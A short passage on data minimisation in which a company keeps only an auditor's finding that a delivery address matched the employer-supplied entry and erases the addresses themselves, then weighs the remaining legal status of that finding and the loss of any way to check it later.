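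The company could also let the auditor finish, then erase the addresses and keep only the finding: "The delivery address matched the current entry, which the employer had supplied." This answers the employer's question without naming a city. The finding may still be personal data if it is linked to Mara's order, so it would need its own legal ground and expiry date. If the employer later disputed the finding, nobody could check it against the original entries.
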